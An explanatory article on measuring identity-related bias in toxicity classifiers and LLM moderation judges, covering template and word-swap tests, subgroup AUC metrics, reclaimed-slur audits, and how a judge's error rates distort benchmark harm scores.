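To find out whether a judge reacts to the mention of a group, testers change only the group that a sentence names. Many of their methods come from Jigsaw, whose researchers investigated why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data. They trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also held in the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). The same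 calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black".

A classifier trained on data like these can do fairly well by treating "gay" as a sign of abuse. It would need many more harmless comments containing the word to learn that the rest of the sentence matters. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembled them in both its length and its use of "gay".

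Testing on ordinary comments did not reveal the error, because only about one comment in 200 contained "gay". The classifier's AUC on that test was 0.96.

Dixon and colleagues built a test from sentence templates with a blank for an identity term. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever group fills the blank, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Filling the templates with 50 terms gave about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since the sentences are otherwise alike, a higher false positive rate for "gay" than for "Canadian" must come from how the classifier scores the term.

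They summarised the results by adding up the absolute differences between each term's FPR and the overall FPR. The sum makes it easy to compare two models, but it doesn't show whether the judge flags a term too often or too rarely, so a tester also needs the FPR for each term.

Whether a raised score hurts anyone depends on how a site uses it. If the site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose harmless comments. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

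### Measuring the shift without a threshold

AUC needs no threshold, but the AUC within a group can be high even when the judge overrates the toxicity of all that group's texts. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with invented scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The AUC was 0.93 within each group but 0.79 for all three together, because harmless comments with "short" scored higher than many toxic comments with the other words.

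The solution is to compare the texts that name the group with all the other texts, known as the background. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines three AUCs that differ only in where the harmless and harmful texts come from.

| Measure | Harmless texts | Harmful texts | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
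| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | The judge confuses harmful and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Group | Background | False alarms on texts about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Group | Missed abuse in texts about the group |

Suppose a judge scores three harmless background texts at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and two harmful ones at 0.60 and 0.80. Among texts that name the group, it scores three harmless ones at 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70, and two harmful ones at 0.85 and 0.95. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. The BPSN AUC is 4/6, or 0.67, because two of the group's harmless texts score above the harmful background text at 0.60. With a threshold of 0.55, the judge flags all the harmful texts but also two of the group's three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 clears those two but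 misses the harmful text at 0.60.

On the templates, the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". A value below 0.5 means harmless sentences with "homosexual" usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. The subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0 for both words, so the problem was false alarms, not missed abuse. By version 6, after Jigsaw had added harmless examples to the training data, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

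Another of Borkan and colleagues' measures, the average equality gap, detects the smaller shift that remained after retraining. For harmless texts, it is 0.5 minus the chance that a background text scores above a text about the group. Zero means no shift, and 0.5 means that the text about the group always scores higher. For "gay", the gap was 0.48 in version 1 and 0.47 in version 6. In version 6, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored above a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time, though usually by too little to score above a toxic one. At a low threshold, such a shift could still produce extra false alarms.

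These measures replaced an earlier one, pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had introduced with the templates. Pinned AUC is the AUC of a mixture containing equal numbers of texts from the group and from the whole test set. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the same team showed that it is a weighted average of the three AUCs in the table and the AUC of the background alone. The weights depend on how many harmful and harmless texts each half of the mixture contains.

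If both halves are evenly split between toxic and harmless texts, each of the four AUCs makes up 25% of the pinned AUC. If two-thirds of the group's texts are toxic, the weight of the BPSN AUC, which detects false alarms, falls to about 17%. The team tested this by deleting half of the harmless sentences with "gay" from the template set. The pinned AUC of Perspective's first version rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. Real comments are even less balanced. In a set of 1.8 million that Jigsaw released, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. With those shares, the BPSN AUC would make up about 10% of the pinned AUC.

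### Error rates at five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of commercial services, reported in *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service (a separate product from Perspective), Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They used four labelled data sets and compared eight groups. Each cell in the table gives the FPR, then the miss rate.

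| Data set | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen: veiled hate, partly machine-written | 7%, 52% | 39%, 36% | 16%, 64% | 6%, 33% (see below) | 1%, 75% |
| SBIC: veiled hate and stereotypes, written by people | 13%, 25% | 50%, 22% | 32%, 42% | 9%, 53% | 22%, 55% |
| Civil Comments: longer, explicit comments | 8%, 8% | 58%, 2% | 20%, 28% | 17%, 26% | 3%, 21% |
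| HateXplain: short, explicit posts | 44%, 20% | 77%, 4% | 61%, 10% | 41%, 9% | 42%, 21% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of the texts were hateful, so a false positive rate of 5.6% and the reported accuracy of 70.3% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, where hateful sentences mostly avoid slurs, Perspective flagged almost no harmless sentences but missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. Both results are consistent with classifiers that depend heavily on particular words. The threshold also contributed to the misses, since Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83 and a lower threshold would have caught more hate. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, released, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three sets, so a supplier's own test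 data can overstate how well its classifier performs.

Google's service produced the most extreme result for a single group. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. Even if it caught all 200 hateful texts, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, an FPR of at least 92.5%. The pinned AUC for these texts was 0.49, so changing the threshold would not have helped much. Pinned AUC's main weakness matters less here because the set was evenly split between hateful and harmless texts.

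To see what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the score of a misjudged sentence, then classified 928 false positives and 1,086 misses by hand. In 27% of Microsoft's false positives and 6% of Perspective's, the sentence was neutral and the group's name raised the score. Veiled hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often lowered the score. The researchers judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were mislabeled and actually hateful, so some of the published FPRs are probably a little too high.

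### Swapping one group for another

A higher error rate for one group could mean that the texts about it were harder to judge. A word-swap test rules out that explanation by changing only the name or identity term in a sentence. In an early example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

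Hartmann and colleagues ran a larger version with 34 pairs of terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, then subtracted the score of the marginalised version from the score of the dominant one. A negative result means naming the marginalised group raised the score.

The average was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A rise of 0.24 would take a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Testing only the broader label would have missed most of the problem. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores at all five services. OpenAI's service reacted least to identity terms overall. Amazon's reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, but not when the sentence was already hateful. Differences were generally smaller in hateful sentences,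 whose scores were already close to the maximum.

Google's service had high error rates on texts about Muslims, but swapping in "Muslim" did not change its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors, and a swap test measures only the effect of the words on its list. They drew no conclusion about disability, because they had too few sentences. They say the templates contain no disability terms, but Dixon and colleagues' list includes "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed".

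### Different groups, different reasons

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at false positives but covered more groups, including dominant ones. They tested Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Their data consisted of 543,859 short texts, including comments, tweets and the Jigsaw templates, and 23,722 texts closer to what people write with AI. The second group combined a set from OpenAI's moderation research with film and television plot summaries. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or programme was rated suitable for teenagers aged 13 or 14.

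For services that return a verdict, they divided each group's FPR by the overall FPR. For services that return only scores, they divided the median score of the group's harmless texts by the median for all harmless texts. OpenAI's service returns both. The table shows the group with the worst ratio in each case.

| Service | Ratio based on | Short texts | AI-related texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Scores | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
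| Google | Scores | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| OpenAI | Scores | Non-Christian religions, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI | Verdicts | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | Verdicts | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude prompt | Verdicts | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a high FPR. OpenAI's service flagged only about 3% of all harmless AI-related texts, so its ratio of 5.05 corresponds to about 15% of the harmless texts about men. The Claude prompt had a lower ratio but flagged about 25% of them. One of the published figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation, because multiplying the Claude prompt's reported overall FPR on short texts, 0.6, by its ratio of 1.97 for texts about white people gives an FPR above 100%.

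The reasons for the false alarms differed by group. Services that report categories tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about gay or straight people for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. A single toxicity score would hide these differences. Developers need to know about them because the harmless examples that might correct one association would do little to correct another.

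Part of Google's 3.58 may reflect correct topic labels. Google's service also scores texts for topics such as "Health" and "Religion & Belief", and Proebsting and colleagues used the highest score from any category. A harmless text about Hinduism should score high for religion. A site that blocked text on any high score would still block such a text, but could avoid this by ignoring the topic categories.

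Perspective had the lowest worst-case ratio, even among score-based results alone, and Proebsting and colleagues credit Jigsaw's long work on the problem. The fair comparison is with other score-based results because the method greatly affects the figures. For the same AI-related texts, OpenAI's figure was 1.88 from scores and 5.05 from verdicts.

But Perspective's ratios on the templates alone were 3.6 for LGBT terms, 2.92 for disability and 2.28 for "straight" and similar terms, even though Jigsaw wrote those templates. By Hartmann and colleagues' figures, Perspective also missed a lot of veiled hate, which a ratio of false positives doesn't measure. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Perspective treated harmless natural text about different groups more evenly than its competitors did.

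### Why text about men and white people was flagged too

If judges reacted only to the names of groups that people often attack online, texts about men and white people should have had ratios near 1. The result for men may come largely from how the data were assembled. Of the 784 AI-related texts tagged as about men, 384 (49%) came from the OpenAI set, where the tag depended on a list of slurs, slang and neutral terms. The share for women was 13%. Plot summaries written for a general audience are probably easier to judge than texts collected to test a moderation system. If so, a group with a larger share of its texts from the OpenAI set would have a higher FPR even if the judge ignored identity.

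The other groups fit this explanation. Non-Christian religions had the second-largest share from the OpenAI set (22%), after men, and one of these two groups had the worst ratio in five of the six AI-related results. Straight people and Christians, the two groups that Proebsting and colleagues found largely unaffected, had the smallest shares (0.5% and 4.5%).

A regression in the same paper gives a better comparison because it estimates the effect of each group tag while holding constant the other tags, the text's length, whether its tag came from a slur or slang term, and which of the two parts of the data it came from. At the three services that return verdicts, mentioning men multiplied the odds of a false flag by 1.3 to 1.6, and mentioning women multiplied them by 1.9 to 2.1. Mentioning non-Christian religions had the largest effect, multiplying the odds by 3.1 for OpenAI and up to 5.4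 for Llama Guard. The extreme ratio for men therefore seems to come mostly from the sample, but the effect for non-Christian religions looks real.

The result for white people holds after the same adjustment. Mentioning them multiplied the odds of a false flag by 3.3 for Llama Guard, compared with 2.4 for non-white groups, and the increase was also larger for white people at the other two services. One likely reason is that people who write "white" in an online comment are often arguing about race, and the regression doesn't account for topic or tone. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 wrongly flagged short texts from each service and found that 42 of OpenAI's and 35 of the Claude prompt's were about politics, often in an argumentative tone.

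Another possible reason is that writers seldom mention that someone is white. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found that language models misread harmless template sentences as negative more often when the sentences were about white people than when they were about most other racial groups. They suspect that the models have rarely seen phrases such as "a white cartoonist", because American writers tend to state a person's race only when the person isn't white. Their experiments measured sentiment, not toxicity. To confirm the explanation, they would need to train a model from scratch on text that consistently states everyone's race, which they have not done.

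If they are right, many word-swap tests have a faulty baseline. Suppose a judge scores a sentence about "a CEO" at 0.05, "a Latino CEO" at 0.10 and "a white CEO" at 0.15. A test that compares only the last two would suggest that the judge favours Latinos, although mentioning them doubled the score. Hartmann and colleagues found that terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than the "white" versions, and an inflated baseline could explain part of that. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that names no group. That version is not a perfect control, since readers and models may take "a CEO" to mean a white man.

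### What each kind of text can miss

Templates also understate some problems, because real people rarely write such simple sentences. Borkan and colleagues had raters mark the groups mentioned in 450,000 real comments. The raters could recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss. Both tested versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. The newer version was clearly less biased on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its new training examples, but the improvement was much smaller across comments of all lengths.

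A judge can also pass a template test because its developer trained it on similar sentences, as OpenAI did. On the Jigsaw templates, OpenAI's judge had a ratio of 0.1 for non-Christian religions, far below the average for all terms. Its ratio for those religions was 2.19 across all the short texts, which were mostly real comments. For LGBT terms, its ratio was 3.59 even on the templates.

Tests on real text show how often users would meet false alarms, but the group's name, the topic, the tone or a bad label could be the cause. A tester can narrow this down by taking harmless real texts that the judge flags, removing or replacing the identity term, and scoring them again. If the score falls sharply, the term was an important cause. If it hardly changes, the judge is probably reacting to something else, and adding harmless sentences with the same term to its training data is unlikely to help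 much.

The same check is useful for newer judges, because general-purpose language models can also make this mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, includes a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not. One sentence can't establish an error rate for any of these models, but Llama and Mistral made much the same mistake that Jigsaw found in its classifier almost a decade earlier.

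## Testing reclaimed slurs and other in-group speech

"I am a gay man" is harmless whoever writes it, so a judge that flags it is wrong. Slurs are harder to classify. A Black man might use the n-word to greet a friend, and a stranger might type the same sentence to insult him. Someone who knows both people can usually tell the difference, but a judge often receives only the sentence, with no information about who is speaking, whom they are addressing or how well the two know each other.

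The problem extends beyond slurs, because some groups trade insults as a sign of affection, which linguists call mock impoliteness. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) describes it as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility, and uses Perspective to score drag queens' tweets. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Perspective ranked tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. To some extent Perspective was working as designed, since its toxicity score measures rudeness and a white nationalist can write politely. The ranking also doesn't show whether slurs, swearing or sexual jokes raised the scores.

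### Same word, different purpose

A tester can isolate the effect of a slur by comparing texts that share the word but use it for different purposes. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes this comparison in its set of 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen of its 29 tests cover different kinds of hate, and the other 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. In one test the slur is an insult ("You are just a [slur] to me"). In another, a member of the group uses it in a friendly or proud way, as when a Black speaker boasts of being the freshest in the room. People from the relevant groups confirmed that the reclaimed uses were realistic, and five trained annotators labelled every text.

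Around the end of 2020, the team tested four hate speech classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, trained on the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had studied. The others were Perspective's identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and a commercial service called SiftNinja. The four classifiers correctly left only 18.5% to 39.5% of the reclaimed uses unflagged. The table shows how often each one flagged the two kinds of text.

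| | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs flagged (144 texts) | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs flagged (81 texts) | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |

A good classifier would have a high figure in the first row and a low one in the second. All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The comparison is imperfect because the hateful texts include slurs for Muslims, immigrants and disabled people that never appear in the reclaimed texts, and the classifiers may have seen some of those words too rarely to recognise them.

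A classifier's average score across several reclaimed slurs depends heavily on which slurs the tester includes. Perspective flagged all 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word and all 32 of the f-word (here the anti-gay slur, in its short and long forms), but only four of 15 reclaimed uses of "bitch" and, judging from its overall score, three of 15 uses of "queer". The BERT model trained on the Davidson data flagged only two of the 19 n-word texts, while the one trained on the Founta data flagged all of them. The two models have the same design, so the difference must come from their training data. The Davidson collection has a separate label for offensive tweets, which Röttger and colleagues merged with the harmless ones, and this is probably why the first model learned that the n-word is not necessarily hateful.

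People who face abuse sometimes quote it to condemn it. The same set includes texts that do this, which judges often misclassify, and Perspective flagged 84% of them. Röttger and colleagues had interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and the staff raised this problem more often than any other.

The researchers wrote all these texts to have one right answer and dropped those on which the annotators disagreed. The classifiers therefore failed on easy cases, and a judge that got them right might still fail on real posts.

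### One text, two authors

Dorn and colleagues started with 109 tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and replaced the slur in each with eight LGBTQ slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators rated the resulting texts, with two people assigned to each text. Each annotator rated a text twice, first assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur targets (an in-group author) and then assuming that the author did not (an out-group author).

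The annotators labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful with an in-group author and 82.4% with an out-group author. The correct label for most of these texts therefore depends on whether the author belongs to the group, which the text may not show. For those texts, a judge that gives one label based only on the words must be wrong for one of the two authors.

The annotators' instructions partly explain the size of this gap. The definition of harm listed nine offences that counted only if an out-group member committed them, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority. An in-group author could cause harm only by making someone reasonably fear injury or by defending an oppressive system. Annotators who followed this definition would have labelled far fewer in-group posts harmful even if they disagreed with it.

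The team then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models of the time: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. When annotators judged the texts assuming an in-group author and the prompt didn't mention one, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful texts, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. If it had flagged every text, 15.5% would have been harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 80% of the harmless texts. Telling the models that the author was in-group and giving them worked examples helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but even then at least 60% of every model's flags were wrong.

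When the models weren't told who the author was, GPT-3.5 also missed 36% of the texts that annotators had judged harmful assuming an out-group author, and Mistral missed 68%.

The language models relied more on the word itself than the annotators did. In a regression, the choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings, but at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the prompt gave no information about the author. The models' share fell as the prompt gave more context.

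Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst on 464 texts whose wording shows that the author is in-group, for example by calling the group "us". No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. But F1 falls when harmful texts are rare, and the published figures imply that only 15 of the 464 were harmful. The figures also imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this subset, compared with about 80% in the full set, so it apparently made some use of the clues in the wording.

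The error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample of posts, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. That choice guarantees a poor result for Detoxify and makes one likely for Perspective, since both were trained on Jigsaw's data. The set is useful for comparing judges on difficult cases, but it can't show how often gender-queer users' posts are wrongly flagged as toxic.

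### How much community members disagree

Both of these data sets leave out many of the disputed cases. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) included such cases in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, whose title abbreviates "if you know, you know". They collected 300 posts, 100 for each of the n-word, the f-word and "bitch" (the "b-word"). Black people labelled the n-word posts, LGBTQ people the f-word posts and women the b-word posts. At least five annotators answered up to seven questions about each post, including whether the use was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech.

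The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The first row below combines the two kinds of reclamation they distinguished, pride and in-group closeness.

| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the use is reclaimed | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Agreement on whether it is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
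| Judgements in favour of reporting, in-group author | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Judgements in favour of reporting, out-group author | 56% | 56% | 54% |

For comparison, researchers often treat a score of 0.80 as high agreement. On the n-word, 73% of the judgements were "reclaimed". The annotators agreed with each other about 60% of the time, close to the roughly 61% expected if two people answered at random in that proportion.

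Some disagreements came from missing background knowledge. One tweet referred to women with the b-word and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements came from personal history. In an interview, a trans annotator said that they did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans. On that view, "the LGBTQ community" is too broad a category for deciding who may use the word.

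The annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues agreed far more, with a kappa (a similar measure) of 0.80 for in-group authors. But they had a detailed definition of harm, and the researchers removed 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked people to answer from their own experience. A strict definition can make labels consistent without changing what people would want a platform to do.

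The study had only 21 annotators. They came from professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so they are not typical users. The study still gives good reason not to treat the judgments of one or two community members as correct answers.

For every slur, the annotators were more willing overall to report a post if they assumed its author was out-group. Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it, and its identity-attack scores for the n-word were much closer to the annotators' answers for out-group authors. On average, the score for an n-word post differed by 14 percentage points from the share of annotators who would report it from an out-group author, and by 42 points from the share who would report it from an in-group author. No n-word post scored below 0.40. For the b-word, the average differences were similar, at 22 points for out-group authors and 18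 for in-group authors.

### Eight newer systems

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test eight possible replacements for Perspective. Four were the moderation systems described earlier (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's omni-moderation), and four were general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama). Platforms still use systems like these, but the general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

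The researchers gave each post the label that most of its annotators chose, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", and used Cohen's kappa to compare each system's labels with these. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. About 59% of the posts were labeled "reclaimed". A system that labeled 59% of posts "reclaimed" at random would be right about 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²) and have a kappa of 0. A system that used the label equally often would have to be right about 66% of the time to reach a kappa of 0.30.

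Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, on which only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation exceeded that accuracy, and only when the prompt defined the two labels.

Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model Google built it on, while Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 performed almost equally well. WildGuard did worst. It flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, and its overall accuracy of 37% implies that it also flagged about nine in ten derogatory uses. Its flags on these posts therefore gave no useful information about how the writer was using the word.

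Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, nearly always as hate. Its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", which should exclude friendly uses of a slur, so those flags are errors under its own policy. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear because it lists racial slurs as an example of prohibited content. A platform that wants to allow reclaimed slurs would need to change that wording as well as test the model.

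Omni-moderation often scored reclaimed slurs high for harassment or hate, but it scored many derogatory uses of the b-word near zero for hate. A platform that raised its threshold to protect reclaimed speech would miss even more of this abuse.

### How far to trust the audit

**The labels are unreliable.** The systems agreed with the annotators most on the b-word and least on the n-word, and the annotators' agreement with each other followed the same order. If six people agree no more than chance, their majority vote depends largely on who took part, and even an excellent judge would have a kappa near zero. The low kappa for the n-word is therefore weak evidence for Chance and Chang's conclusion that the systems serve Black users worst, though the conclusion may be true. With 100 posts per slur, a kappa near zero also has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. In addition, 141 of the 300 posts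 come from DynaHate, a data set that people built to expose the weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, so they may differ from ordinary posts.

The annotators had to assume that the author was in-group before deciding whether a use was reclaimed, but the basic prompt for the language models didn't mention this assumption. A model would therefore be marked wrong for calling a post derogatory because its author might be an outsider, even though the annotators were far more willing to report posts by outsiders.

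**The "derogatory" label covers too much.** Annotators could choose pride, in-group closeness or neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. But some posts use the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette. A joke about smoking 20 of them is neither reclaimed nor derogatory, and a judge that rightly passed it could lose a point. A use can also be both reclaimed and derogatory. For the n-word, annotators answered "derogatory" 276 times and "neither" only 161 times, so at least 115 of their 600 judgements described a use as both.

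**The systems were built for different purposes.** WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen what people ask a language model, but this test gave it social media posts that contained no request. The researchers also counted "unsafe" or "harmful request" as "derogatory", although a guard model might flag a post for its sexual or violent content. The omni-moderation labels are even harder to interpret because OpenAI's service normally returns only scores for categories of harm. The paper attributes the written labels to an "integrated configuration" that it does not explain, so a platform using the ordinary service might get different results.

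WildGuard's result depends the least on the quality of the labels. The model flagged nearly everything, so relabelling the posts would hardly change the conclusion that it can't tell the uses apart. The evidence that it over-flags is also strong, since annotators favoured reporting in only a little over half of their judgements even with an out-group author. But the test doesn't show how WildGuard would handle a user's request for a chatbot to edit a poem containing a reclaimed slur, so anyone planning to use it in a chatbot would need to test such requests.

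A better test would give the judge and the annotators the same information. The tester could put each post in a short conversation that makes the speaker's identity clear, then write a second version with an outsider as the speaker. Several community members would say whether they would report each version. If nearly all agree, the tester can count the judge's disagreement with them as a false alarm or a miss. If they are split, publishing the split beside the judge's flag rate is more honest than calling either answer correct.

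A test like this doesn't require a platform to guess who its users are. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because doing so would support surveillance. But without knowing who wrote a post, a judge will still be unable to interpret some posts, and the platform has to decide whether to leave them up, remove them or send them to a human reviewer.

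## Working out how a biased judge distorts a safety score

A safety benchmark usually gives each language model a single score, the share of its outputs that the judge flagged. This score depends on the judge's error rates as well as the model's outputs, though readers tend to treat it as the share of outputs that are harmful. A tester who has measured those error rates on each kind of text can use simple arithmetic to work out how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the judge.

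### From error rates to a flagged share

Let p be the true share of a model's outputs that are harmful. The judge flags a proportion TPR of them, which adds TPR × p to the flagged share. The remaining outputs, a share of 1 − p, are harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a proportion FPR of them. The flagged share, q, is the sum of the two:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a chatbot answers some users in SAE and others in AAE, and 2% of its outputs are harmful in either dialect. The judge catches 80% of the harmful outputs in both, but its FPR is 5% for SAE and 15% for AAE. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs in each dialect.

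| | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | All flagged | Flagged share | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 160 | 490 | 650 | 6.5% | 25% |
| AAE | 160 | 1,470 | 1,630 | 16.3% | 10% |

The chatbot is equally safe in both dialects, but its score makes it look two and a half times as harmful in AAE. Both scores are far above the true rate of 2% because nearly all the outputs are harmless, so even a modest FPR produces more false alarms than there are harmful outputs. A model that never wrote anything harmful would still score 5% in SAE and 15% in AAE.

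Misses have the opposite effect on the score, and they outweigh the false alarms if harm is common enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true harm rate at which the two cancel out. In the notation used here, that rate is p = FPR ÷ (FPR + miss rate). For this judge it is 20% in SAE and 43% in AAE, and below those levels the score overstates harm. A chatbot's harm rate is probably well below both in ordinary use, but it could exceed them in a test designed to provoke harmful output.

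### Recovering the harmful share

Rearranging the formula gives the true harmful share from the flagged share:

p = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For AAE, this is (16.3 − 15) ÷ (80 − 15), or 2%, which is correct. If the tester has only the SAE error rates and uses them for AAE, the result is (16.3 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or about 15%. The SAE estimate is still 2%, so this correction widens the apparent gap between the dialects from 2.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The mistake is easy to make because few published tests give a guard model's error rates on AAE.

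Even when the rates are measured on the right dialect, a small error in the FPR changes the estimate a lot. If the tester puts the FPR for AAE at 14% instead of 15%, the estimate rises from 2% to 3.5%. Putting the TPR at 79% instead of 80% changes it by only 0.03 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that errors in the assumed FPR dominate the bias when harm is rare. At a harmful share of 2%, a small error in the FPR has 49 times the effect of an equal error in the TPR.

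### A safer model with a worse score

The same arithmetic shows how a biased judge can rank two models in the wrong order. Model A's outputs are harmful 1% of the time and name minority groups 40% of the time, perhaps because it teaches history. Model B's outputs are harmful 3% of the time and name minority groups 5% of the time. The judge has a TPR of 80% on all texts, but its FPR is 20% on texts that name a minority group and 2% on other texts. For each model, harm is equally common in both kinds of text.

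Each model's overall FPR depends on what it writes about. For A it is 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 2%, or 9.2%. For B it is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.9%.

| | True harmful share | Correct flags | False alarms | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Model B | 3% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 5.2% |

Model B produces three times as much harm but gets about half the score. An inaccurate judge does not always reverse the order of two models like this. If its error rates were the same for both models, the difference between their flagged shares would be (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. The gap would look too small, but the safer model would still have the lower flagged share as long as the TPR was higher than the FPR. The order reverses here because the FPR differs between the two kinds of text and the models write them in different proportions.

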